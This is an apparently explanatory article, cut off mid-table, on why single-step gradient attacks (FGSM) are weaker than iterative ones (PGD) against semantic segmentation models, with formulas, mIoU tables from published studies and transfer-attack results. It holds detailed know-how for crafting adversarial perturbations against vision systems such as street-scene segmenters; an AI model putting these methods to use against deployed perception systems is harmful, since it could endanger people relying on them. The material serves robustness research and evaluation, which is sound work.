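# Why single-step gradient attacks are weak against vision models with many-part outputs, and why iterative attacks succeed

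## What do single-step and iterative attacks do, and what must they change in a many-part output?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, meant to make a neural network misread it while a person notices little or nothing. Researchers first studied these perturbations mostly on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. Many other vision models produce structured outputs, which are predictions with many linked parts. A semantic segmentation model labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. A detector draws a set of boxes, a pose model places a set of body joints, and an optical-flow model gives a motion vector for every point. Each label, box, joint or vector is one output element.

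Attackers usually find a perturbation by following the gradient of the model's loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. A single-step attack needs the least computation because it computes the gradient once and takes one large step. An iterative attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. When the output has many parts, a single-step attack usually makes only some of them wrong, while an iterative attack can make nearly all of them wrong.

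### The budget and the two update rules

Without a limit on changes, an attacker could replace the image with a different one. The usual limit is the perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the most that any input value (one colour channel of one pixel) may change. A budget of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale of an ordinary digital image. The images within the budget form a box around the original, with one dimension per input value.

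Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, based the limit on the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so a sensible classifier shouldn't react to smaller changes. Experiments often allow much larger ones. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran most of their tests with changes of at most 16/255, which people see as slight noise, if at all. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, went up to 32/255, where the change becomes conspicuous.

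Early attackers searched this space with a general-purpose optimiser, which by the account of Arnab and colleagues took several minutes per attack. Goodfellow and his co-authors replaced the search with one line, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ the correct answer and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ holds one number per input value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number, so every input value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, according to the gradient at $x$. The attack takes one pass of backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in a network.

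Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a smaller version of the same move:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The superscript $t$ counts the steps, and $\alpha$ is the step size, normally well below ε. The gradient now comes from the current image $x^{(t)}$, so each step uses information that wasn't available at the start. The projection $\Pi$ is clipping in this setting. If a pixel value starts at 100 and ε is 8, it must stay between 92 and 108, so a step that takes it to 109 is clipped to 108. A value that starts at 250 can rise only to 255, because the result must still be a valid image.

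Kurakin and colleagues started this procedure from the clean image and named it the basic iterative method. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from a random point in the box, shifting every input value by a uniform random amount between −ε and +ε. With random starts, the attacker can repeat the attack from different points and keep the best result. FGSM is the special case with one step, $\alpha = \epsilon$ and no random start.

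Attack settings vary a lot between papers. Kurakin's group used a step of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which makes 10 steps for a budget of 8. They chose this rule heuristically, to let the image reach the edge of the ε box while limiting computation. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a study of attacks on segmentation, set ε to 0.03 (about 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1) and the PGD step to 0.01, and ran the attack for 3 to 100 steps. The number after an attack's name is its step count, so PGD10 means ten steps. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave every attack in its comparison 300 steps and adapted the step size during the run.

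### What the attacker aims at, and whose gradients the attacker has

Both rules as written are untargeted, meaning that they increase the loss on the correct answer without aiming for a particular wrong one. A targeted attack aims for a specific wrong answer. The attacker replaces $y$ in the loss with the target label and flips the sign of the step to lower the loss on the target. Kurakin and colleagues used targeted attacks because untargeted attacks on ImageNet, which has many classes, often produced uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

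For a segmentation model, the target is a whole map of labels. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) shows an example in which the target for every pixel is "grass" or "sky". A budget of 2/255 was enough to completely change the map of a model with ordinary training.

Both rules also need the gradient of some model. A white-box attacker has the target model and uses its gradients. A transfer attacker, who doesn't have the target model, computes the perturbation on another model, called the surrogate, and relies on images that fool one network often fooling another. Gu and colleagues, for instance, computed perturbations on PSPNet and tested them on DeepLabv3, both widely used segmentation networks.

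Attacks that are strong in the white-box setting don't necessarily transfer to other models. According to Arnab and colleagues, iterative attacks tend not to transfer, and Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SegTrans*, write that two PGD variants designed for segmentation still generally transfer poorly. They attribute this partly to perturbations that fit features specific to the surrogate too closely. A ranking of attacks by white-box damage may therefore not match their ranking by transfer.

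### When one step is already the best attack

It helps to know when FGSM is optimal, since its failures elsewhere must come from some departure from that case. Suppose the loss were exactly linear inside the box. Write $\delta$ for the perturbation and $g$ for the gradient at $x$. Then

$$L(x + \delta) = L(x) + \sum_j g_j \delta_j, \qquad |\delta_j| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } j.$$

Each $\delta_j$ appears in only one term of the sum, and the budget limits each one separately, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own. The largest value of $g_j \delta_j$ within the limit is $\epsilon |g_j|$, reached when $\delta_j = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_j)$. Choosing every $\delta_j$ this way gives FGSM, and its total gain of $\epsilon \sum_j |g_j|$ is the largest the budget allows. The argument still holds when pixels are clipped to valid values, because that limit also applies to each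 value separately.

Real losses are curved. There is nevertheless a real classifier for which the result holds exactly, and it is the simplest one, logistic regression with two classes. The model computes a single linear score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is a vector of weights and $b$ a constant, and predicts class +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. With $y$ equal to +1 or −1, its loss is

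$$L(x, y) = \log\big(1 + e^{-y\,s(x)}\big).$$

This loss is a curved function of the image, but it depends on the image only through $s(x)$ and falls steadily as $y\,s(x)$ grows. Maximizing the loss therefore means minimizing $y\,s(x)$, which is a linear problem. The gradient is $-y\,w$ times a positive number, so its sign is $-y \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w)$ at every point of the box. One FGSM step lowers $y\,s(x)$ by exactly $\epsilon \sum_j |w_j|$, the most that any perturbation within the budget can achieve. The step flips the prediction if the image's margin, the amount by which the score favours the correct class, is smaller than this, and no allowed perturbation can flip it if the margin is larger. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) derives the same formula for the worst case and describes FGSM as the best attack of this kind on linear models.

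On this classifier, every PGD step points in the same direction, so the image moves to the corner of the box that FGSM reaches in one step, and stays there. PGD can even do slightly worse than FGSM. With ε = 0.03, three steps of 0.01 and a random start, about half of all values begin on the wrong side of the original and can't reach the edge in time. A few more steps close the gap, but PGD then takes several times as much computation as FGSM and does no better.

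The damage can still be large because tiny changes add up over many inputs. Suppose an image has 224 by 224 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 150,528 input values, and the weights have an average size of 0.001. A budget of 8/255 then shifts the score by about 4.7. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a one-step attack on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They used a large ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but people can still read the digits because they are nearly pure black and white.

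All of this assumes a single linear score, an assumption that fails with three or more classes, even when every class score is linear. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) shows that FGSM then takes the sign of a mixture of the classes' weight vectors, in which each wrong class counts in proportion to its current probability. The resulting step need not be the quickest way to reach any particular wrong class.

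The paper's remedy is to treat each wrong class in turn as a two-class problem against the correct class, solve each problem, and use the perturbation budget on the most promising one. When the scores are linear, one step still solves each problem, so a classifier with ten classes needs nine one-step attacks and no iteration. This works because a classifier has only one prediction to change, and the attacker can choose whichever wrong class is nearest.

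### One perturbation, 100,000 predictions

A segmentation model gives each of $N$ pixels $K$ scores, one per class. The softmax function turns each pixel's scores into probabilities, and the pixel's label is the class with the highest score. Arnab and colleagues shrank Cityscapes street scenes to 1024 by 512 pixels to save memory, but each image still has 524,288 labels, each chosen from 19 classes. According to Croce and colleagues, an attacker has to flip 100,000 or more predictions.

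The obvious attack loss is the one that the model's designers used in training, the average cross-entropy over pixels:

$$L(x, y) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_i(x)$$

where $p_i(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class at pixel $i$. Some papers use the sum instead of the average, which makes no difference to FGSM or PGD, since both keep only the sign of the gradient. Neither update rule needs any change. The attacker computes one gradient of this average and moves the image, and all $N$ terms have to make do with the same perturbation.

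For a classifier, the higher the loss on the one label, the more likely the error. Gu and colleagues point out that this relationship breaks down in segmentation, because raising the loss on a pixel that is already wrong increases the average loss without causing another error. Suppose an image has four pixels and two classes, so that a pixel is wrong when its correct class has a probability below 0.5. One perturbation lowers all four probabilities to 0.4, which makes every pixel wrong and gives an average loss of 0.92. Another leaves three pixels at 0.9 and lowers the fourth to 0.001, which makes only one pixel wrong but gives an average loss of 1.81. An attacker who maximises the average loss would prefer the second perturbation.

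The loss −log $p$ grows without limit as $p$ goes to zero, so a small set of pixels that are already wrong can dominate the average, as Matyasko and colleagues warn. Gu's group therefore tracked the share of misclassified pixels alongside the loss. Later attacks change the loss function.

### Counting the damage

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the correct label. It is easy to read, but large classes swamp small ones. The more common measure is intersection over union (IoU), which takes each class separately:

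$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ counts the pixels of the class that the model labels correctly, $FP$ the pixels that it wrongly assigns to the class, and $FN$ the pixels of the class that it misses. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes, and a lower mIoU under attack means a stronger attack.

In an invented scene of 100 pixels, 90 are road and 10 are pedestrian. On the clean image, the model labels 88 road pixels and 8 pedestrian pixels correctly and confuses the two classes on the other four. Attack A makes the model label all 10 pedestrian pixels as road and changes no other predictions. Attack B makes it label 50 of the 88 correct road pixels as pedestrian.

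| | Pixel accuracy | Road IoU | Pedestrian IoU | mIoU | IoU ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 96% | 95.7% | 66.7% | 81.2% | 1.00 |
| Attack A | 88% | 88.0% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 0.54 |
| Attack B | 46% | 41.3% | 12.9% | 27.1% | 0.33 |

Attack A changes only eight predictions and lowers the model's accuracy by 8 points, but it nearly halves the mIoU because mIoU gives the pedestrian class the same weight as the road class.

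In practice, testers add up the pixel counts over the whole test set before they compute the mIoU. Croce and colleagues note that an attacker who works on one image at a time therefore can't minimise the mIoU directly. They also object to the common practice of leaving background pixels out of the count, since an attacker can't realistically spare the background. An mIoU that includes the background measures something slightly different from one that leaves it out.

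The last column of the table is the IoU ratio, the IoU on attacked images divided by the IoU on clean ones. Arnab and colleagues adopted it to compare networks that differ in accuracy before any attack. The ratio is always at least as high as the mIoU under the same attack, because the clean IoU is at most 1. Under attack A, the mIoU is 44% and the IoU ratio is 54%, with the same pixels wrong in both cases.

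## How large is the gap on segmentation models, and does it ever reverse?

Within a budget of 8/255, one FGSM step removes 41% to 74% of the mIoU of a model trained only on clean images, while ten PGD steps remove 87% to 99%. These ranges cover ten white-box comparisons, four from Gu and colleagues and six from *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). PGD lowers mIoU more than FGSM in all ten, by at least 14 points. In other tests, FGSM is the stronger attack at very large budgets on one dataset and in some transfer attacks.

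### One step against ten and a hundred

Gu's group attacked PSPNet on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, and Pascal VOC, a dataset of internet photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. FGSM took a single step of 0.03, while PGD started from a random point and took steps of 0.01. The table gives the mIoU in percent. Its last two rows are for adversarially trained models, which learned from attacked images generated anew during training, here with three-step PGD.

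| PSPNet | Clean | FGSM | PGD10 | PGD100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, VOC | 76.64 | 36.76 | 5.21 | 3.37 |
| Standard, Cityscapes | 73.98 | 43.76 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| PGD3-trained, VOC | 74.51 | 55.33 | 20.04 | 13.89 |
| PGD3-trained, Cityscapes | 71.28 | 57.5 | 28.79 | 3.95 |

On the standard models, the first ten steps cause almost all of the drop in mIoU, and the next ninety lower it by less than two more points. DeepLabv3 behaves in nearly the same way. On VOC, its mIoU falls to 37.59 under FGSM and 4.36 under PGD10. On Cityscapes, it falls to 42.79 under FGSM and 1.07 under PGD10.

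A better loss function strengthens the single-step attack only a little. When Gu and colleagues made FGSM ignore the pixels that the model already got wrong, PSPNet's mIoU fell to 30.80 on VOC and 38.53 on Cityscapes. Those scores are five or six points lower than under standard FGSM, while the gaps between FGSM and PGD10 are 32 and 43 points.

An FGSM test is most misleading for adversarially trained models. On Cityscapes, the adversarially trained PSPNet keeps 81% of its clean mIoU under FGSM, which looks like a successful defence, but only 6% under PGD100. Ten PGD steps aren't enough to reveal this drop, since the model's mIoU is still 28.79 at that point and falls to 17.3 after 20 steps and 9.29 after 40. FGSM and PGD10 also rank the two adversarially trained models in the wrong order, because the Cityscapes model scores higher than the VOC model under both attacks but far lower under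 PGD100.

Not every adversarially trained model declines this much as the attack takes more steps. A PSPNet that Gu's group trained with seven-step PGD had an mIoU of 26.00 on Cityscapes under PGD10 and 22.8 under PGD100.

FGSM changes the image more than PGD does, yet it does less damage. When He's group attacked DeepLabv3 on VOC images, the mIoU was 34.0 under FGSM and 9.4 under PGD. The peak signal-to-noise ratio of the attacked images, where a higher value means less noise, was 30.18 decibels for FGSM and 39.70 for PGD. These values correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 7.9 and 2.6 on the 0 to 255 scale, so PGD's perturbation was about a third the size of FGSM's. FGSM pushes nearly every input value to the edge of the box, while PGD leaves many of them well inside because the gradient's sign can change between steps and some of the moves cancel out.

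All these networks are convolutional. He and colleagues also show one PGD attack on MaskFormer, a segmentation model that uses the newer transformer architecture. Under the attack, the model labelled every pixel in the image "towel".

### How the gap depends on the budget and the network

An older comparison by Arnab and colleagues covers many more networks and budgets. Their tables list nine networks on 346 VOC images and six on 500 Cityscapes images, with eight budgets from 0.25 to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale. They ran two iterative attacks, both starting from the clean image. One is untargeted, like FGSM, and the other targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability at each pixel. The main text reports only the targeted attack, and the untargeted results are in the supplement.

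On VOC at a budget of 8, the single-scale version of Deeplab v2, a predecessor of DeepLabv3, keeps an IoU ratio of 37.7% under FGSM and 15.5% under the targeted iterative attack. The iterative attack is stronger, as usual, but the gap is smaller than the one Gu's group later measured on PSPNet.

Arnab's group followed the step rule of Kurakin and colleagues, which gives very few steps for small budgets. The table lists the step count and the number of networks on which the untargeted iterative attack reached a lower mIoU than FGSM.

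| Budget ε | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 36 |
| VOC, iterative wins (of 9) | tie | tie | 1 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Cityscapes, iterative wins (of 6) | tie | tie | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The ties at ε = 0.25 and 0.5 are exact because the rule allows only one step of size 1, and clipping cuts that step back to ε. This makes the iterative attack identical to FGSM.

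At a budget of 1, the iterative attack has only two steps, each as large as the whole budget. The first step produces the same image as FGSM. If the gradient for an input value then changes sign, the second step returns that value to its original level, and the attack ends before it can move the value in the opposite direction. On VOC, this made the attack weaker than FGSM on eight of nine networks, but on Cityscapes it was stronger on all six, sometimes only slightly. Both results are weak evidence about iterative attacks with a reasonable number of steps.

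With a budget of at least 4 and at least five steps, the untargeted iterative attack does more damage than FGSM on every VOC network. A larger budget also helps FGSM little on these networks. As the budget grows from 4 to 32, PSPNet's mIoU under FGSM falls from 33.8 to 29.2, 26.7 and 21.2. Under the iterative attack, it falls from 16.5 to 7.8, 5.2 and 2.8. FGSM with a conspicuous perturbation of 32 does less damage than five small iterative steps with a budget of 4.

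Arnab and colleagues mainly studied which architectures resist attack best, and their answer depends partly on the attack. A segmentation network usually contains a backbone, an image-classification network that extracts the features. Networks with a ResNet backbone, which has shortcut connections between layers, were more robust than those with VGG, a plain chain of layers. FCN8s, one of the earliest fully convolutional segmentation networks, allows the cleanest comparison because its two versions have almost the same clean mIoU (68.7 with VGG and 68.8 with ResNet). At a budget of 8 on VOC, FGSM reduces mIoU to 19.9 with VGG and 32.0 with ResNet. The untargeted iterative attack reduces it to 10.0 and 14.2, so ResNet's advantage shrinks from about 12 points to about 4.

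PSPNet has the best clean mIoU of the nine VOC networks and ranks third under FGSM at this budget, but it drops to seventh under the untargeted iterative attack. The multiscale version of Deeplab v2 processes the image at three resolutions and keeps the most confident prediction for each pixel. It ranks first under both attacks, although its mIoU falls from 39.2 under FGSM to 20.9 under the iterative attack.

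Single-step attacks can also make a larger network look more robust than a smaller one, an advantage that disappears under iterative attacks. Earlier work on classifiers had linked small networks to greater vulnerability. On Cityscapes, Arnab's group found that E-Net, which has 1.5 megabytes of parameters, was often about as robust as Dilated-Net, which has 512.6. Dilated-Net had a clear advantage only under single-step attacks with budgets of 4 or more. At a budget of 8, it kept 21% of its clean mIoU under FGSM, while E-Net kept 11%. After ten steps of the untargeted iterative attack, Dilated-Net kept 8% and E-Net kept 11%.

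### The reversal on Cityscapes

In the Cityscapes row of the last table, the gap reverses at large budgets. At a budget of 32, FGSM beats the untargeted iterative attack on five of six networks and the targeted attack from the main text on all six. Arnab and colleagues called this unexpected, because a single-step attack searches along only one line in the space of images, while an iterative attack can explore far more of it.

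PSPNet's IoU ratio under FGSM at a budget of 32 is 2.5% on Cityscapes and 27.9% on VOC, while the iterative attacks are about equally effective on both datasets. Arnab and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, that Cityscapes, whose street scenes vary less and whose labels include "stuff" such as road and sky, may lead networks to learn weights that are more susceptible to single-step attacks.

A more mundane explanation is that the main text compares attacks with different aims. FGSM only has to make pixels wrong, while the iterative attack tries to turn each pixel into its least likely class, which is harder. The supplement makes it possible to check this, since it has targeted and untargeted versions of both the single-step and the iterative attack. These are the mIoU values on Cityscapes at a budget of 32:

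| Network | Clean | FGSM | One step, targeted | Iterative, untargeted | Iterative, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-Net | 53.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| ICNet | 56.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| FCN8s (VGG) | 62.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Dilated-Net, front end only | 59.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Dilated-Net, full | 62.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| PSPNet | 74.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 8.8 |

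Part of the reversal comes from comparing an untargeted FGSM attack with a targeted iterative one. When both are untargeted, FGSM's lead on PSPNet shrinks from 6.9 points to 2.4. But FGSM still leads on five networks when both attacks are untargeted, and on all six when both are targeted.

The effect is also small by this point. Every untargeted attack in the table leaves an mIoU below 5, so both attacks have already destroyed the output. At a budget of 8, where more of the output survives, the untargeted iterative attack produces a lower mIoU than FGSM on five of six networks, though only by 0.1 on E-Net. PSPNet's mIoU is 16.0 under FGSM and 8.9 under the iterative attack. ICNet is the exception, at 4.5 under FGSM and 7.6 under the iterative attack.

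The two single-step columns never differ by more than 0.1, even though one attack moves away from the correct labels and the other moves towards the least likely ones. The direction does matter at smaller budgets. With a budget of 2, PSPNet's mIoU is 46.0 under FGSM and 51.3 under the targeted step. So a perturbation of 32 on every input value probably acts largely as heavy noise, whose exact direction is unimportant. If so, random signs of the same size should do similar damage, which would be easy to test.

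The step rule also keeps the iterative attack from adding as much noise as FGSM. With 36 steps of size 1, an input value reaches the perturbation limit of 32 only if at least 34 of the steps go in the same direction. FGSM moves nearly every value to that limit in one step. The step rule can't be the full explanation, because the iterative attack follows the same rule on VOC and beats FGSM on all nine networks. The datasets differ in how badly the networks cope with FGSM's large perturbations, which gives some support to the suspicion about the dataset.

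Still, the two experiments differ in more than the dataset. For Cityscapes, Arnab's group mostly used public models and halved the image resolution, although most of these networks were trained on full-resolution crops. Halving the resolution alone lowers PSPNet's clean mIoU from 79.7 to 74.4. For VOC, they retrained PSPNet. Networks already running outside their training conditions may lose more accuracy under heavy noise.

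Cityscapes doesn't favour FGSM in general. In the later experiments by Gu's group at 8/255, Cityscapes has the wider gap, with the standard PSPNet scoring 43.76 under FGSM and 0.96 under PGD. Their PGD steps of 0.01 are also larger relative to the budget, so an input value can cross the whole box in about six steps and still have steps left to reverse direction.

### When the perturbation has to work on another model

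The reversal that matters more in practice occurs in transfer attacks. Arnab and colleagues attacked single-scale Deeplab v2 with a ResNet backbone, using a budget of 8, then tested the perturbed VOC images on other networks. The table gives IoU ratios in percent.

| Network under test | FGSM | One step, targeted | Iterative, untargeted | Iterative, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate itself | 37.7 | 35.1 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
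| Deeplab v2 (VGG) | 66.9 | 63.8 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| FCN8s (VGG) | 65.8 | 64.7 | 86.0 | 84.9 |

Both iterative attacks do about twice as well as the single-step ones on the surrogate. But on the VGG networks, the iterative attacks remove only about 15% of the IoU, while the single-step attacks remove about 35%. The aim of the attack makes hardly any difference there, so the reversal comes from the iteration.

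The usual explanation is overfitting. The first gradient reflects features that many networks share, while later gradients increasingly reflect details of the surrogate, such as the exact position of its decision boundaries. An attack fitted to these details can fail even when only the image scale changes. When Arnab's group computed the targeted iterative attack on Deeplab v2 at half resolution and ran the same network at full resolution, the IoU ratio was 100%, meaning the attack had no effect. FGSM did only slightly better, with a ratio of 93.6%.

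But FGSM's perturbations are also larger, and that alone may make them transfer better. Experiments by He and colleagues help separate the two explanations. They tested several attacks at 8/255, with ten steps for the iterative ones, on twelve pairs of surrogate and target models. FGSM transferred better than PGD in six pairs and worse in the other six, so the 2018 result isn't a general rule.

Which attack transfers better is partly related to the models' architectures. PGD won all four transfers between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 models, and FGSM won all four from a ResNet model to one with VGG or MobileNet, a small backbone for phones. In the other direction, PGD won from VGG to ResNet and FGSM won from MobileNet to ResNet. Fitting the surrogate's details seems to hurt transfer less when the target shares them, as one would expect if PGD overfits to the surrogate.

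He's group then used methods designed to help attacks transfer between classifiers. One of them, Diverse Inputs, randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation can't depend on a single view of it. Its perturbations are as large as PGD's by the signal-to-noise measure, but they transfer better. When attacks made on the ResNet-50 model are transferred to the ResNet-101 model on VOC, the target's mIoU is 29.3 with Diverse Inputs and 42.3 with PGD. Because the perturbations are the same size, this is good evidence that overfitting makes PGD's attacks transfer less well.

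Another method adds Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the earlier gradients and evaluates each new gradient a little ahead of the current image. This keeps the direction of the steps more consistent. The method beat FGSM in all twelve pairs. Its typical change is about 5.8 on the 0 to 255 scale, more than twice PGD's but still below FGSM's 7.9, so the size of the change probably explains some of its success, but not all.

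Combining methods can improve transfer further. With a MobileNet surrogate and a ResNet-50 target on Cityscapes, the target's mIoU was 47.4 under PGD, 33.6 under FGSM and 29.8 with Nesterov momentum. It fell to 12.9 when He and colleagues combined momentum with Diverse Inputs and a third method that smooths the gradient. They also ran a small trial on Segment Anything, a model that outlines the object a user points to. Perturbations computed on its smallest version, with a budget of 12/255 and 16 steps, transferred to the two larger versions in the examples they show. In that trial, the combined attack transferred less well than momentum alone.

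The results differ again with adversarial training. Gu's group computed PGD100 perturbations on an adversarially trained PSPNet and tested them on adversarially trained DeepLabv3 models on VOC. One of these models had an mIoU of 16.94 under the transferred attack, slightly lower than its 18.24 under a white-box PGD100 attack. For another model, the white-box attack was stronger, with an mIoU of 10.98 compared with 14.87 under the transferred attack. Running 100 steps on PSPNet evidently didn't ruin the transfer here. Adversarially trained networks may rely on more similar features, though two models are weak evidence for that.

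*FSPGD* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that plain PGD still transfers poorly between standard models and traced this to where the attacker measures the loss. At 8/255 on VOC, PGD cut the mIoU of a PSPNet surrogate with a ResNet-50 backbone to 7.7, but only reduced that of a DeepLabv3 target with ResNet-101 from 82.9 to 59.4. CosPGD, an attack designed for pixel-wise predictions, lowered the surrogate's mIoU further, to 1.8, but left the target's higher, at 64.4.

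FSPGD, an attack from Park's group, computes its loss on features from the middle of the network instead of on the output. It pushes these features away from those of the clean image. It also pushes apart the features of regions that were similar in the clean image, such as the two wheels of a bicycle, because a segmentation model uses such similarities to label objects consistently. Otherwise, it updates the image as ordinary PGD does, in many small steps. FSPGD left the surrogate at 3.4 and the target at 16.8.

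The choice of layer had a large effect. When Park and colleagues applied the same loss to a late layer of the surrogate's backbone, the surrogate's mIoU fell further, to 1.9, but the target's stayed at 72.0. Late features are closer to the surrogate's final decision, and a perturbation that fits them closely is of little use against another network. Iterative attacks can therefore transfer, as long as they target features that the two networks share.

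## Why can one gradient not serve many outputs at once?

A single-step attack moves each input value once, up or down. Segmentation networks combine information from large parts of the image, so each move affects many output pixels and may lower the margin of one while raising the margin of another. Such conflicts would not arise if every output pixel had its own input values. FGSM resolves them by adding up the gradients from all the output pixels and taking the sign of the sum. The result depends on each pixel's weight in the sum, and cross-entropy gives the most weight to pixels that are already wrong.

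### The gradient as a weighted sum over pixels

Let $u_{ik}$ be the score of class $k$ at pixel $i$, and $p_{ik}$ the probability that softmax computes from the scores. As before, $p_i$ is the probability of the correct class. Croce and colleagues use the chain rule to split the gradient into contributions from single pixels. For the average loss, this gives

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, \nabla_x u_{ik}.$$

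Each $\nabla_x u_{ik}$ is the direction to move the image to raise one score at one pixel, and $w_{ik}$ is its weight in the loss gradient. For cross-entropy, the weight is $p_{ik}$ for a wrong class and $p_i - 1$ for the correct one. A step along the gradient therefore pushes the correct score down and the wrong scores up.

The $K$ weights of a pixel always add up to zero, so their sum can't measure how much the pixel counts. Their length (the root of the sum of squares) can:

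$$\|w_i\|^2 = (1-p_i)^2 + \sum_{k \neq y_i} p_{ik}^2.$$

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to $1-p_i$. The sum of their squares is smallest when the $K-1$ wrong classes share this amount equally, which gives $(1-p_i)^2/(K-1)$. It is largest when a single wrong class has all of it, which gives $(1-p_i)^2$. Hence

$$(1-p_i)\sqrt{\frac{K}{K-1}} \;\le\; \|w_i\| \;\le\; (1-p_i)\sqrt{2}.$$

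Croce's group proves the same lower bound but a looser upper one, $\sqrt{(1-p_i)^2 + (1-p_i)}$. The difference matters for confident pixels. At $p_i = 0.99$, their bound on the length is 0.10, while the true maximum is 0.014.

With two classes, the lower and upper bounds coincide, and the length is exactly $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_i)$. A badly wrong pixel with $p_i = 0.01$ therefore has 99 times the weight of a pixel with $p_i = 0.99$. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, the ratio is between 72 and 136, depending on how the wrong classes share the remaining probability. If 10% of the pixels in a two-class image are wrong with $p_i = 0.01$ and the other 90% are right with $p_i = 0.99$, the wrong pixels supply 92% of the total weight, although the attacker has nothing more to gain from them.

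The weight multiplies $\nabla_x u_{ik}$, which measures how strongly the scores react to the image, so a wrong pixel whose scores hardly react can still contribute little.

Most evidence from real attacks measures the loss, not the gradient. Gu and colleagues tracked the losses of correct and wrong pixels separately while attacking an adversarially trained PSPNet, and the wrong pixels made up most of the total. Their share of the loss overstates their share of the gradient. When the probability of a pixel's correct class falls from 0.1 to 0.000001, its loss rises sixfold, from 2.3 to 13.8, but the factor $1-p_i$ in its gradient rises only from 0.9 to almost 1. The pixel therefore counts about as much in the gradient at 0.000001 as at 0.1, but it never drops out of the sum.

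Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) warn in *CosPGD* that after the first few errors, PGD may therefore keep raising the total loss without changing any more labels.

Like wrong pixels, barely correct pixels also outweigh confident ones in the gradient. With two classes, a correct pixel at $p_i = 0.6$ counts 40 times as much as one at $p_i = 0.99$. Even if a model makes no mistakes on the clean image, its first gradient therefore mainly reflects the pixels that are easiest to flip.

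The sign function makes the imbalance worse. At each input value, FGSM keeps only the sign of the weighted sum, so the input moves by the full ε in the direction of the side with more weight, even if the difference is slight. For pixels on the other side, this is a full step in the wrong direction, which can make them harder to flip than they were on the clean image.

### Two pixels that one step can't flip

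An invented example with two output pixels and two input values is small enough to follow completely. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the changes to the inputs, in units of ε, so that each must stay between −1 and 1. Each pixel has two classes, a margin $m$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is cross-entropy written in terms of the margin. The margins are

$$m_1 = 1 - d_1 - 3d_2, \qquad m_2 = 4 + a\,d_1 - b\,d_2,$$

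where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. On the clean image, $m_1 = 1$ and $m_2 = 4$, so both pixels are right and pixel 2 is much more confident. Raising $d_2$ lowers both margins. The conflict is over $d_1$, because raising it lowers the margin of pixel 1 but increases that of pixel 2.

Write $q = 1/(1+e^{m})$ for the probability of the wrong class, which is the pixel's weight up to a constant. The gradient of the summed loss is then

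$$\left( q_1 - a\,q_2,\;\; 3q_1 + b\,q_2 \right).$$

The second entry is always positive, so every attack raises $d_2$ as far as it can. The outcome therefore depends on $d_1$, which depends on whether $q_1$ is larger than $a\,q_2$.

In case A, $a = 4$ and $b = 7$. On the clean image, $q_1 = 0.269$ and $q_2 = 0.018$, so $q_1 - 4q_2$ is positive and FGSM moves to $(1, 1)$. There, $m_1 = -3$ and $m_2 = 1$, so pixel 1 is wrong by a wide margin and pixel 2 is still correct. A shorter step in the same direction would also leave pixel 2 correct. The attacker could have flipped both pixels by moving to $(-1, 1)$, where the margins are −1 and −7.

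PGD starts in the same direction. The table shows PGD's steps from the clean image, with a step size of 0.25. A margin of exactly zero still counts as correct.

| Steps taken | $(d_1, d_2)$ | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | $q_1 - 4q_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0 | 3.25 | 0.35 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 | 2.5 | 0.43 |
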